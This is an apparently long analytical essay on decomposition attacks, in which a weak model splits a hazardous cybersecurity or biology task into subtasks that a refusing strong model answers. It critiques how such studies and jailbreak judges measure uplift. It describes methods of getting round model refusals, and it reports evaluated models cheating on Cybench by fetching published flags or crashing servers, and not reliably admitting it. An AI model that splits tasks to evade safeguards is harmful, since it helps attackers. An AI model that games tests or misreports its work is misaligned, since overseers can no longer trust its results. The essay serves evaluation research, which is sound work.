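The attacker can restore context by putting more of it into each subtask. This is safe for the attacker when the missing fact is something like an altitude, which doesn't reveal the purpose to the consultant. It is harder when the missing fact is the purpose itself, or something close to it. The attacker also has to know that the fact matters. If Maria has never heard that altitude affects cooking, she has no reason to mention it.

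### Fragments that do not fit together

Even if every answer suits the task, someone still has to combine them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, ranging from financial analysis to software repair. It covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, and held the total amount of reasoning text constant.

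In the arrangement closest to naive recomposition, several agents worked in isolation and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. These teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. Teams whose orchestrator checked the contributions before combining them reached 46.3%, so checking removed almost all of the loss.

Isolated agents also had a higher rate of overlooking something already established, at 24.1% compared with 8.3% under a checking orchestrator. Their rate of logical contradictions was 16.8%, compared with 9.1% under the orchestrator.

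Kim and colleagues report that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central orchestrator amplify them only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work arises when coordination fails. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The log-based estimate also did not significantly predict success by itself once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

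The experiment may also overstate how much an attacker would lose by splitting up a task. The total budget was fixed, so each member of a team had less room to reason than a single agent had, but an attacker can usually pay for more. A strong orchestrator also seems to matter less than strong workers. On a web-browsing benchmark, centrally organised teams did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than the other way round, in all three model families tested. Decomposition attacks also combine a weak orchestrator with strong workers, although in the benchmark the workers had no reason to refuse and the orchestrator had no reason to hide anything from them.

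Combining fragments can introduce new errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports tests of 19 models on simulated editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from coding to music notation. By the end of long jobs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content, and the other models did worse. The errors were few but severe, and gave no outward sign. An orchestrator that merges fragments into a growing plan does similar work, often with a weaker model than these, so it can damage parts that were right when the consultant wrote them.

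### When errors accumulate

Whether errors accumulate depends first on how much the steps rely on one another. In a financial analysis benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, agents could study revenue, costs and market conditions separately. A single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a central orchestrator 63.1%. Even a team whose agents worked in isolation did better than a single agent. In another of their benchmarks, a planning task set in the game Minecraft, each action changes what is possible next. There, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%. The two benchmarks scored almost the same on the researchers' measure of complexity, so complexity alone doesn't explain the difference.

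Laban and colleagues found the same pattern with translation. The two models they tested translated a German document about as well when given two sentences at a time as when given the whole document at once, since most sentences can be translated on their own. The standard score they used is poor at detecting problems that span sentences, such as a term that changes halfway through, so it may have missed some loss of quality.

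An attacker can sometimes make the steps less dependent on each other by deciding in advance how the parts will connect. If Maria decides that the roast has the oven until six and the bread goes in afterwards, each friend can work within those limits without knowing about the other dish. But she can set those limits only if she foresees the clash over the oven, which takes some of the same knowledge as splitting the task well.

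The other deciding factor is whether anyone can detect a wrong step before the next one builds on it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives a lower bound on the reliability of a chain of steps from the reliability of each step. The bound applies only if the model is capable of every step and few undetected errors reach later steps. According to the paper, open-ended writing, planning without intermediate checks and tasks with no test of whether a step is correct may not meet these conditions. Software often meets them, because a programmer can run each part and see whether it works.

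Dependence between steps does the most damage when errors are hard to detect. If the steps are separate, an unnoticed error spoils one part and leaves the rest usable. If they are closely linked but easy to test, the attacker can correct each one before going on, as the million-move puzzle shows. If they are linked and the attacker can test only the finished product, $p^n$ is a better estimate of the chance of success, and a failed test doesn't show which step to repeat.

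A test also has to come early enough to be useful. Maria can tell that the beans are hard by tasting one, but if she first tastes them when forty guests are sitting down to eat, she has no time to cook them again.

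## Measuring finished tasks instead of answered subtasks

Suppose a model answers 95% of the subtasks an attacker sends it. The attacker completes 10% of tasks by combining the answers, compared with 8% when working alone. The model's uplift is therefore 2 percentage points, despite its 95% answer rate.

Refusals explain little of the gap between the 95% of subtasks answered and the 10% of tasks finished. If each task has six subtasks and refusals occur at random, the attacker gets all six answers on about 74% of tasks. Most of those attempts still fail because an answer is wrong, a subtask is missing or the pieces don't fit together. Counting answered subtasks doesn't measure any of these failures.

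An uplift of 2 points is also hard to tell from chance. With 250 tasks in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 points either way. Distinguishing 10% from 8% reliably takes about 3,200 tasks per condition, or somewhat fewer if both conditions use the same tasks.

### Six measures of success

Misuse experiments measure success at different points between the first answer and the final harm. The table applies six of these measures to the application Maria wanted for tracking loans from a neighbourhood tool shed. Measures lower in the table show more about whether the attack works.

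| What the experiment records | In Maria's case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered | She gets a reply to every question | The replies may be wrong |
| A judge rated the combined text harmful | A reader agrees that the code looks like a loan tracker | The code may not run |
| The text was accurate | Each piece of code and advice is correct | A part may be missing, or the parts may not fit |
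| A program passed an automatic check | The tracker passes a set of tests | It may contain the expected results and do nothing else |
| A person completed the task | Volunteers record loans and returns with it | They might have managed as well with a notebook |
| Harm followed | Fewer tools go missing (here, a benefit) | The tools might have come back anyway |

The measures are ordered by what they assess, not by how well each study was run. A careful automatic check on hundreds of tasks can be more informative than a trial with eight people. Success on one measure also doesn't imply success on all those above it, since a person with some skill can finish a task despite bad instructions.

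### What judges count as harmful

Most published success rates for attacks on language models come from an automated judge, usually another model that classifies the answer as harmful or not. The choice of judge can change the rate considerably. In a 2025 experiment with 500 requests for malicious code, a single model judge counted 93.8% of the attempts as successes, while a panel of models counted 73.2%. A manual check showed that single judges often counted incomplete programs as successes. The lower figure also comes from models' judgments, so it does not establish that the programs worked.

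Judges can also err in the other direction. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with the majority vote of human raters on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. If half the answers in a test are harmful and these error rates hold, the measured success rate would be about 58% with the classifier and 3% or 4% with the least sensitive chat model.

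Retrying makes false alarms more serious. Many experiments count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of several attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, an attack that makes 100 attempts and gets only harmless answers has an 87% chance of counting as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports one comparison in which an attack that relied on many samples had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

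The same audit used 6,642 human labels to test four automated safety judges, which were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict. The test was harder than everyday use because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. Even a judge that matched the human labels perfectly would not show whether an answer works, because the raters scored whether the model had complied with the request and could label malicious code harmful even if it would not run.

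### How accurate the answers are

Checking whether dangerous instructions are correct takes an expert, and there is often no unrestricted version of the model to compare against. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to treat mathematics or biology as forbidden, or reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous. They applied eight known jailbreaks and checked the models' answers against an answer key.

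If a model gets a share $b$ of the questions right before any of this, and a share $j$ of those it answers under the jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

$$\frac{b-j}{b}.$$

The tax reached 92% in the worst case. After such a loss, a model that normally solves 94 of 100 school mathematics problems would solve seven or eight, even if it answered all of them. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so getting past a refusal does not inevitably make answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak obtained an answer and how accurate the answers were. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, while accuracy under attack fell by as much as 26%.

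Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% under the strongest attack on deployed filters. Nikolić and colleagues had found that larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, but they tested an older generation and a mostly different set of jailbreaks.

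Averages over short questions may understate the loss on longer work. Across all models, Zhu and colleagues measured a loss of 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to comply with all requests lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks.

These percentages don't apply directly to decomposition attacks, where the attacker sends questions the consultant is willing to answer and loses accuracy through missing context and faulty assembly. But the experiments do show that even a high answer rate is not evidence of accuracy.

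The jailbreak tax compares the attacked model with the same model at its best, while uplift compares an attacker using the model with an unaided attacker. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%, but an attacker who would get 10% right unaided still gains 35 percentage points by using the model.

### Passing a check without solving the task

With software, a program can test the finished product, which removes most of the human judgement from grading. But the test may not measure what the researchers want to know. Cybench, for example, is a set of security exercises in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The automatic check only compares strings, so an agent that finds the flag in a published solution also passes.

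Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 of these exercises with web access and no instruction against cheating. They then audited every run with a model judge, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer. Of 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, mostly by searching the web for solutions. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when counting only passes without cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten exercises, two of them without cheating.

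Removing the tainted passes doesn't give a model's true ability either, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out. Without an instruction against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 exercises, eight of them cleanly. With one, it passed 20, all cleanly. The average clean rate rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination only once and warn that a difference of four exercises or fewer for one model may be chance, but Opus 4.8 gained 12 clean passes.

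Other audits give lower figures, partly because they count different things. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in 2025 that at least 0.3% of their Cybench runs succeeded through cheating. The 37.1% from Kouremetis and colleagues is a share of passes, and the comparable figure is about 15% of all runs. This is still much higher, probably because Kouremetis and colleagues defined cheating more broadly and had no rule against it in their baseline.

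Every model in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, counting both successful and failed attempts. AISI staff read the transcripts behind their published capability results by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. Asking the models whether they cheated can't replace this review, because they did not reliably admit it.

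Attackers can take shortcuts too, so whether cheating on a test matters depends on whether the same shortcut exists outside it. A published solution to a well-known exercise is no use against a system that nobody has broken into before. Hamin and Edelman describe a different case, in which agents passed the check in at least 4.8% of runs by crashing a server instead of exploiting the flaw that the task was about. Crashing a real server can do damage, but it is not evidence of the skill that the benchmark was meant to measure.

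### People and consequences

A trial in which people attempt the task covers what automatic checks leave out, including whether someone can follow the instructions and notice when something has gone wrong. Its main weakness is the small number of participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists earlier human studies, including laboratory studies with eight and ten people. If five people work alone with an 8% chance of success each, and five others use a model and have a 10% chance each, there is about a 39% chance that nobody in either group succeeds.

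Detecting rare successes requires far larger groups. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the group with AI as a reasonable start for detecting a success that occurs about 1% of the time. Even then, there is a 37% chance that nobody succeeds. The paper also says that recruiting a truly representative group is probably impossible. Such trials are slow and expensive, and their scoring can be wrong, as when one laboratory trial counted an incorrect step as correct.

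Researchers can't run an experiment that waits for real harm, so they estimate it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with attackers who make little or no use of AI. It breaks the risk they pose into factors such as how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed at each tactic and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then judge how far a given benchmark result should change each factor, and a simulation combines their estimates. Such a model can connect a test score to expected damage, but errors in the score carry over to the estimate. If cheating has inflated a pass rate, the estimate of harm will also be too high.

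Recorded harm is the most direct evidence, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the model. A lack of recorded harm may mean only that few people have tried.

### Comparisons that isolate the consultant's contribution

Even a good measure of success needs a baseline. The word "uplift" does not specify one, which is partly why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary term. For people who use AI, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. The separate scores are needed because a ratio alone does not show how low the starting rate was.

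A decomposition attack needs a slightly different set of comparisons because the attacker usually has more than a consultant. Attackers also use a harness, which is software around a model that keeps notes, runs tools and retries failed steps. Let $a$ be the success rate of the attacker alone, $h$ the rate with the harness but no consultant, and $c$ the rate with both. The total gain is then

$$c-a=(h-a)+(c-h).$$

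Only the second term is the consultant's contribution. In the opening example, $a$ is 8% and $c$ is 10%. If the harness alone would have brought the attacker to 9%, the consultant added 1 percentage point, and refusing every subtask would have prevented only that increase.

The harness can improve quality more than the consultant does. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that on hazardous biology requests, the orchestrator's average quality score was 62.3 out of 100 alone, 75.3 with the harness, and 83.1 with both the harness and a consultant.

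The remaining comparison is to give the strong model the whole task directly. If it complies and does as well as the split version, the attacker has no reason to split the task. If it fails, the researchers need to find out whether it refused or lacked the ability, which they can do by testing a version without safeguards. A task that the strong model cannot do even without safeguards is a poor test of whether splitting recovers its abilities.

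The tasks also have to leave room for improvement, but Brown and colleagues argue that web searches and unrestricted open models already solve most existing safety tests. The assisted and unassisted attackers should otherwise have the same tools, because if only the assisted attacker can search the web, any answers found there will count as the consultant's help.

### What DecompBench measures

DecompBench, the benchmark that Kothamasu and colleagues built for their experiment with software agents, does measure whether whole tasks are completed. Its 253 tasks average six subtasks each. Each task has a list of checkpoints, most of them conditions that the test environment must meet at the end, such as a particular record being in a database. A task counts as a full success only if it passes every checkpoint.

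Fixed rules decide about 75% of the checkpoints. GPT-4o decides the rest, in whole or in part, by judging qualities such as whether a document is convincing. On a sample of 150 of these checkpoints, it agreed with one of the researchers 91% of the time.

Six of the seven agents fully completed between 42.7% and 68.3% of the split tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the unsplit ones. Partial credit would have made the attack look stronger. Claude Opus 5 passed 61.9% of the checkpoints on split tasks but fully completed only 42.7% of the tasks.

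In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failures other than refusals, the first error came in the last third of the subtasks. In one run, the agent misread a reply and passed a wrong value to the later steps. It reported success throughout, but the final check found none of the required changes.

DecompBench has a weaker comparison with an unaided attacker. It tests the direct request, but its only stand-in for an attacker working alone is the small Llama model without refusals, which passed 5.9% of the checkpoints on the whole tasks and was never given the split ones. The results therefore don't show how much of the help came from the stronger agents and how much came from GPT-4o's list of steps.

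The results for Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model and the least restrictive of the seven agents, suggest that the list of subtasks itself helped. The model refused about 24% of the whole tasks and completed about 21% of those it accepted. When the tasks were split into subtasks, it refused almost none and completed about 33% of those it accepted. This comparison is rough because the tasks it refused may have differed in difficulty from the others. Giving the small Llama model the same subtasks would be a better test. If Llama completed 30% of the tasks with them, the stronger agent would account for about 38 points of GPT-5-mini's 68%.

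## What experiments with a weak model and a strong one have found

Three other studies come closer than DecompBench to isolating what the strong model adds. Each pairs a weak model with a strong one that refuses harmful requests, and compares the pair with the weak model alone. Jones and colleagues mostly had another model judge the results. Brown and colleagues used questions with fixed answers, and Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft relied mainly on software tasks that a program can grade.

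A weak model paired with a strong one usually did better than the weak model alone. The size of the improvement depends on what counts as "alone" and on which weak model splits the task and recombines the answers.

### Splitting by hand and splitting by machine

Jones and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of their paper in July 2025, but they ran the experiments in spring 2024, so the models are now several generations old. The strongest language model in the pairings was Claude 3 Opus, and the weak ones included Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

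In the manual experiments, the researchers decided in advance how to divide a whole class of tasks. In the largest set, each of the 300 tasks was to write a program that does a stated job but contains a particular security flaw. The strong model wrote a program without the flaw, and the weak model then added it. A similar experiment combined two image generators to produce explicit pictures.

The automated experiments, in which the weak model devised the subtasks itself, covered 130 hacking scripts, as well as tweets meant to lower a particular person's opinion of a politician.

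Jones and colleagues also ran a control in which the weak model did every part of the split task itself, to separate the benefit of splitting from the benefit of the strong model. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task and models | Weak model, whole task | Weak model, split task | Weak and strong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed program, split by hand (Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus) | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
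| Flawed program, split by hand (Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Explicit images of unrealistic scenes, split by hand (Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| Hacking script, split by machine (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 10.8 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| Tweets for one simulated user, split by machine (Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 47.3 | 68.0 | 71.7 |
| Tweets for two simulated users, split by machine (Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 17.7 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

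The strong model by itself succeeded on at most 1.5% of the tasks in any row, mainly because it refused.

For Llama 2 70B, nearly all of the gain came from the strong model. Llama scored low because it couldn't write the program. It refused 46% of the undivided requests, but even in the control, where it refused only 3%, it succeeded just 3.3% of the time.

The pattern was different for the tweets. With one simulated user, splitting alone raised Mistral's success rate from 47.3% to 68.0%. Adding Claude 3 Opus raised it by a further 3.7 points, a difference about as large as its standard error. Without the control, the whole 24-point rise would have seemed to come from the strong model.

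In a summary for lay readers, Jones and colleagues say that combinations of models sometimes beat single models by a factor of ten. Two of the manual experiments in the table showed gains of that size. On the hacking scripts, where the weak model had to find its own subtasks, success only doubled, from 14 to 28 of the 130 tasks. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern fits the sceptics' view that splitting a task into subtasks is a large part of the work. In the manual experiments, people had already done the splitting. There was also little to assemble, since the weak model received one finished program or picture and had to change one thing about it.

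The evidence that the results worked is weak. The researchers didn't run the programs. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each one would do its job and contain the flaw, and some of them struggled to judge this without a model's help. For the tweets, they had GPT-4 role-play the target and predict the target's reaction. The evidence is strongest for the images, which the researchers labelled by eye, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

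Brown and colleagues also object that later strong models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published, so an attacker could ask for the finished program directly. The larger Claude 3 models did refuse almost every time, but the direct requests stated their malicious purpose openly, which may account for some of the refusals. The experiments show that pairing models helps when the strong one refuses a task and the weak one can't do it, but they are weaker evidence that attackers were often in that position.

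### Fifty questions that strong models refuse

To create that position deliberately, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions about hazardous biology into more harmful ones. They kept only the questions that passed three tests. DeepSeek-V3, a Qwen3 model and GPT-4.1 all had to choose the same answer, which showed that a capable model could answer the question. Safety-trained Claude models had to refuse it, and weak models had to get it wrong in at least four runs out of five. Of the 4,042 questions that passed the agreement test, the Claude models refused 1,227, and 50 made it into the benchmark.

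The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that could send the strong model up to twelve subtasks per question. GPT-5 scored 1.3% when it received the questions directly. When Qwen split the questions and recombined the replies, the score was 45.3%, and it rose to 50.6% after Brown and colleagues trained Qwen to write better subtasks. The best of four jailbreaks reached 18.7% on GPT-5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.0% directly, 41.6% with the untrained Qwen and 46.0% with the trained one. The best jailbreak on Claude did about as well, at 46.7%.

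The rise from 1.3% to 45.3% overstates what GPT-5 contributed. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so GPT-5's direct score is far below the 25% that an attacker would get by picking one of four options at random. If an attacker knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

A score of 45.3% then corresponds to knowing about 27% of the answers, and 50.6% to knowing about 34%.

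A control that Brown and colleagues ran for another purpose provides a better baseline. Qwen wrote the subtasks, answered them and recombined the answers without a strong model. It scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the number of subtasks. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5 added about 12 to 18 points to the untrained version of the attack, which is still a substantial gain but much less than 44 points.

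In the control, Qwen did better than chance without help, even though the filters had kept only questions that the weak models nearly always got wrong. Working through subtasks may have improved its reasoning, or some of its earlier failures may have been bad luck. Selecting tasks because a model has failed them tends to produce a baseline that is too low, a problem that also affects the Microsoft study.

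### What multiple choice leaves out

Multiple choice also makes the attacker's job easier. Qwen saw the four options when it wrote the subtasks, so it could ask about them, knowing that one was right. Someone trying to cause harm has no such list. Qwen also only had to pick a letter at the end, not fit a dozen fragments together into something that works. Partly wrong fragments can still point to the right option, but they could easily ruin a plan. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that useful knowledge gets through in pieces, but it provides little evidence about whether an attacker can build anything from them.

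The answer key has weaknesses too. It relied on agreement between three models instead of an expert's check, and one of them, GPT-4.1, had written the questions. If the models share a misconception, the key contains it, and an attacker gets credit for repeating it.

Brown and colleagues offer some evidence that the answer key is sound. Across ten models with low refusal rates, scores on the new questions correlated at 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for the original questions. A key full of random errors would not produce such a high correlation, but errors that strong models share could, because the models best at biology might also agree most often on the same wrong answers. Such errors would affect both GPT-5 and the control, though perhaps not equally, so the difference between their scores is more trustworthy than either score.

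The results are also imprecise because there are only 50 questions. For a score near 50%, the choice of questions alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. Repeated runs reduce the noise from the models' varying answers, but not this error.

### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Splitting a question lowers accuracy when the strong model is willing to answer directly, as Brown and colleagues found with GPT-4.1 on the milder original questions. This rules out the explanation that the attack works simply because breaking up a question gives a model more chances to think. Splitting avoids refusals but loses some accuracy, so it helps the attacker only if refusals would have lowered accuracy more.

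The results for other strong models fit that account. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most of the harmful questions when asked directly, scoring 64.7%. Splitting raised this to 79.3%, but all four jailbreaks scored 86% or more. For o3-mini, which scored 77.7% when asked directly, splitting added only about four points. Splitting helps an attacker most when the strong model tends to refuse whole tasks but answer their parts.

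The quality of the subtasks also matters. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen on only harmless questions, but this raised the attack's success rate from 52.0% to 68.8% with o3 and from 52.8% to 65.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without a strong model, the trained Qwen did no better than before, so the training had improved how it asked questions rather than its biology. Wu and colleagues also found that a small model can learn from a larger one how to split questions. These results count against the idea that splitting questions well is a scarce skill, at least for single multiple-choice questions.

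A larger weak model raised the score further but left less room to improve on what that model could score alone. Four large open-weight models scored between 71% and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen2.5-72B gained 10 points over its score without help. Qwen3-235B gained nothing with GPT-5 but about 12 points with Gemini 2.5, so the lack of gain was specific to its pairing with GPT-5. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, partly because it had refused many of the direct questions.

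Brown and colleagues also made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way. The gains were smaller, partly because the strong models refused fewer of these questions to begin with.

### How the Microsoft study defines a recovered task

A September 2026 study by Russinovich and colleagues used whole cybersecurity tasks instead of multiple-choice questions. Four open-weight models with their refusals removed served as orchestrators, each inside a harness. The strong models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, served as consultants. The consultant received each subtask in a fresh session and had no access to the system under attack.

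The study covers 43 Cybench exercises and 43 tasks from BountyBench, a benchmark built on known flaws in real software. In the BountyBench tasks, the agent must produce an exploit, and a program checks that the exploit succeeds on the flawed version of the software and fails once the official fix is in place.

The researchers wanted to count only tasks on which the consultant could make a difference, so they first ran three baselines. For an orchestrator $m$ and a strong model $f$, a task $t$ is a candidate if all of these hold:

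- $f$ solves the whole task in at least one of up to three attempts;
- $f$ refuses the whole task once the researchers add an instruction that forbids such help;
- $m$ fails the task in every attempt with the harness but no consultant.

They fixed this set, $C_{m,f}$, before allowing any consultation. The orchestrator then had up to three attempts at each candidate with the consultant's help. Let $S(m,f,t)$ be 1 if any of those attempts succeeds and 0 otherwise. The recovery rate is

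$$U(m,f) = \frac{1}{|C_{m,f}|}\sum_{t \in C_{m,f}} S(m,f,t).$$

On Cybench, for example, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 exercises. The orchestrator, Gemma-4-31B, failed 14 of those 32 with the harness alone. When it could consult GPT-5.5, it solved eight of the 14, a recovery rate of 57%.

| Orchestrator | Cybench, GPT-5.5 | Cybench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
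| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

These fractions are hard to compare because each pairing has its own set of candidates. Gemma-4-31B recovered 78% of its Cybench candidates with Opus and 57% with GPT-5.5, but Opus had solved fewer exercises, so its set was smaller and contained different tasks. A recovery rate also covers only the candidates, not the whole benchmark. Gemma-4-31B solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks with the harness alone, and the three it recovered with GPT-5.5 would raise its total to 17, or from 33% to 40%.

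Across the pairings, consultation recovered 43 of 122 candidates on Cybench but only 9 of 83 on BountyBench. These totals are a rough guide because the same tasks recur in several pairings, but one would expect a lower recovery rate on BountyBench if assembly were a bottleneck. A Cybench answer is just a short string, while BountyBench requires a set of files that must work together on a system the orchestrator did not build.

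The choice of orchestrator mattered at least as much. All 14 candidate tasks for Gemma-4-31B with GPT-5.5 were also candidates for the smaller Gemma-4-12B, because both models had failed them alone. With GPT-5.5 as the consultant, Gemma-4-31B solved eight of them and Gemma-4-12B solved none.

### Why one orchestrator succeeded and another failed

Russinovich and colleagues compare Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B on a single BountyBench task. The two models are about the same size and used the same harness and consultants. Both had failed the task alone. Gemma then solved it with each consultant, while Muse failed all six of its attempts.

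Gemma first read how the grader would test the result and found the relevant part of the software by itself. It then queried the consultant for one missing piece and tested it. The test failed for a different reason, related to how the software was installed, so Gemma queried the consultant about that and used the answer. A third query helped it combine the tested pieces. Each successful run took three consultations and eleven rounds of work.

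Muse consulted far more often, with 18, 21 and 27 consultations in its three attempts with Opus. Only 19 of the 66 replies were refusals. But Muse kept asking the consultant to read files that only Muse could open, even after the consultant answered that it didn't have them. Muse also kept asking about facts it had already received.

The difference came from Gemma's work between questions. It checked each fragment before relying on it, kept track of what it had settled, and used every failed test to choose the next question. It didn't need a complete list of subtasks at the start, which supports the view that splitting the task along the way can replace much of the knowledge otherwise needed in advance. Gemma still needed a test environment that showed what was wrong.

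This is one task, and Russinovich and colleagues note that the two models differ in training as well as size. They also report that Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 BountyBench tasks without a consultant, but with GPT-5.5 as the consultant, Gemma recovered three of nine candidates and Qwen recovered none. They take this to mean that being able to use a consultant is partly separate from being able to solve tasks alone. That may be right, but the numbers are small. If the two models were equally good at using a consultant, a gap of that size would still appear about one time in five.

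### Refusals that came from an added instruction

The second condition in the candidate rule limits how far the cybersecurity results apply to real attackers. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 solved every candidate task when the researchers gave it to them whole, with the companies' ordinary safeguards in place. They refused only after the researchers added a stricter instruction. An attacker with normal access would have had no reason to split these tasks. GPT-5.5 solved all 14 of the Cybench candidates for Gemma-4-31B when asked directly, but only eight were solved by going through the orchestrator.

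Russinovich and colleagues defend the instruction to refuse help with attacks as a measurement tool. They regard their results as conservative because the instruction also applied to every subtask, so the consultant answered under a stricter policy than usual. This is a fair point about the answering stage, since the orchestrator still got enough from the strong models to finish tasks that it had failed before. But the experiment cannot measure the uplift available from these models as their makers deployed them, because anyone could then get the full capability for these tasks by asking directly.

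The result is more relevant to a future in which providers tighten their rules. It suggests that if a company trained its model to refuse exercises like these, people could still get part of the capability through subtasks. But the experiment used an instruction, and training or a separate filter might block more of the subtasks, or fewer.

### Tasks chosen because the orchestrator had failed them

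The third condition raises the problem of luck. A task becomes a candidate when the orchestrator fails it in up to three attempts, but a model that fails three times may succeed on the fourth. If it has a 20% chance on each attempt, it will fail all three about half the time, and at least one of three further attempts would then succeed about half the time without help. The study would attribute those successes to the consultant.

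A simple calculation shows how much extra attempts could matter. With the harness alone, Gemma-4-31B solved 18 of the 32 Cybench exercises that GPT-5.5 could solve, or 56%. If all 32 were equally difficult for it and its attempts were independent, it would solve 56% of the remaining 14 in another round of three attempts. That is about eight exercises, the same number it recovered with the consultant.

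The assumption of equal difficulty is unrealistic, however. The smaller Gemma-4-12B had solved 11 of the same 32 exercises alone. If all the exercises were equally difficult, it should have solved about seven of the 21 it had failed in a second round without help, but it solved only two with help. Most of its failures were evidently not bad luck. In METR's data on other agents, repeated attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. If Gemma-4-31B's attempts were as consistent as those agents' attempts, and difficulty varied smoothly between tasks, it would solve about two of the 14 in a second round without a consultant.

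Luck may account for a few of the eight recoveries, but probably not most of them. The transcripts of the BountyBench task also show Gemma using a specific answer right after receiving it, which luck doesn't explain. A direct test would give the orchestrator three more attempts at every candidate task without a consultant, and subtract any it solves from the recoveries. Russinovich and colleagues report no such test. They treat the recovery rates as mainly descriptive, because choosing tasks on the basis of failure rules out the usual statistical comparison.

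### The biology scores

For biology, the researchers compared the quality of written answers to 40 hazardous requests, with five answers per request in each condition. Grok-4.3 scored each answer out of 100 using rubrics written by an expert. Gemma-4-31B, the orchestrator, averaged 62.3 alone and 75.3 with the harness. Adding a consultant raised the average to 83.1, whether the consultant was GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.3.

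The 13.0 points that came with the harness are hard to interpret because the harness gave the orchestrator context from the rubric. Knowing what the grader is looking for can raise an answer's score without making the answer any more useful to someone who tries to follow it.

The 7.8-point gain from the consultant is more reliable, because the orchestrator had the rubric context both with and without a consultant. Access to the rubric may still have helped it choose questions that would earn points. The assisted version also had to complete at least ten consultations for each answer, so the extra work may have contributed to the gain along with the consultant's knowledge.

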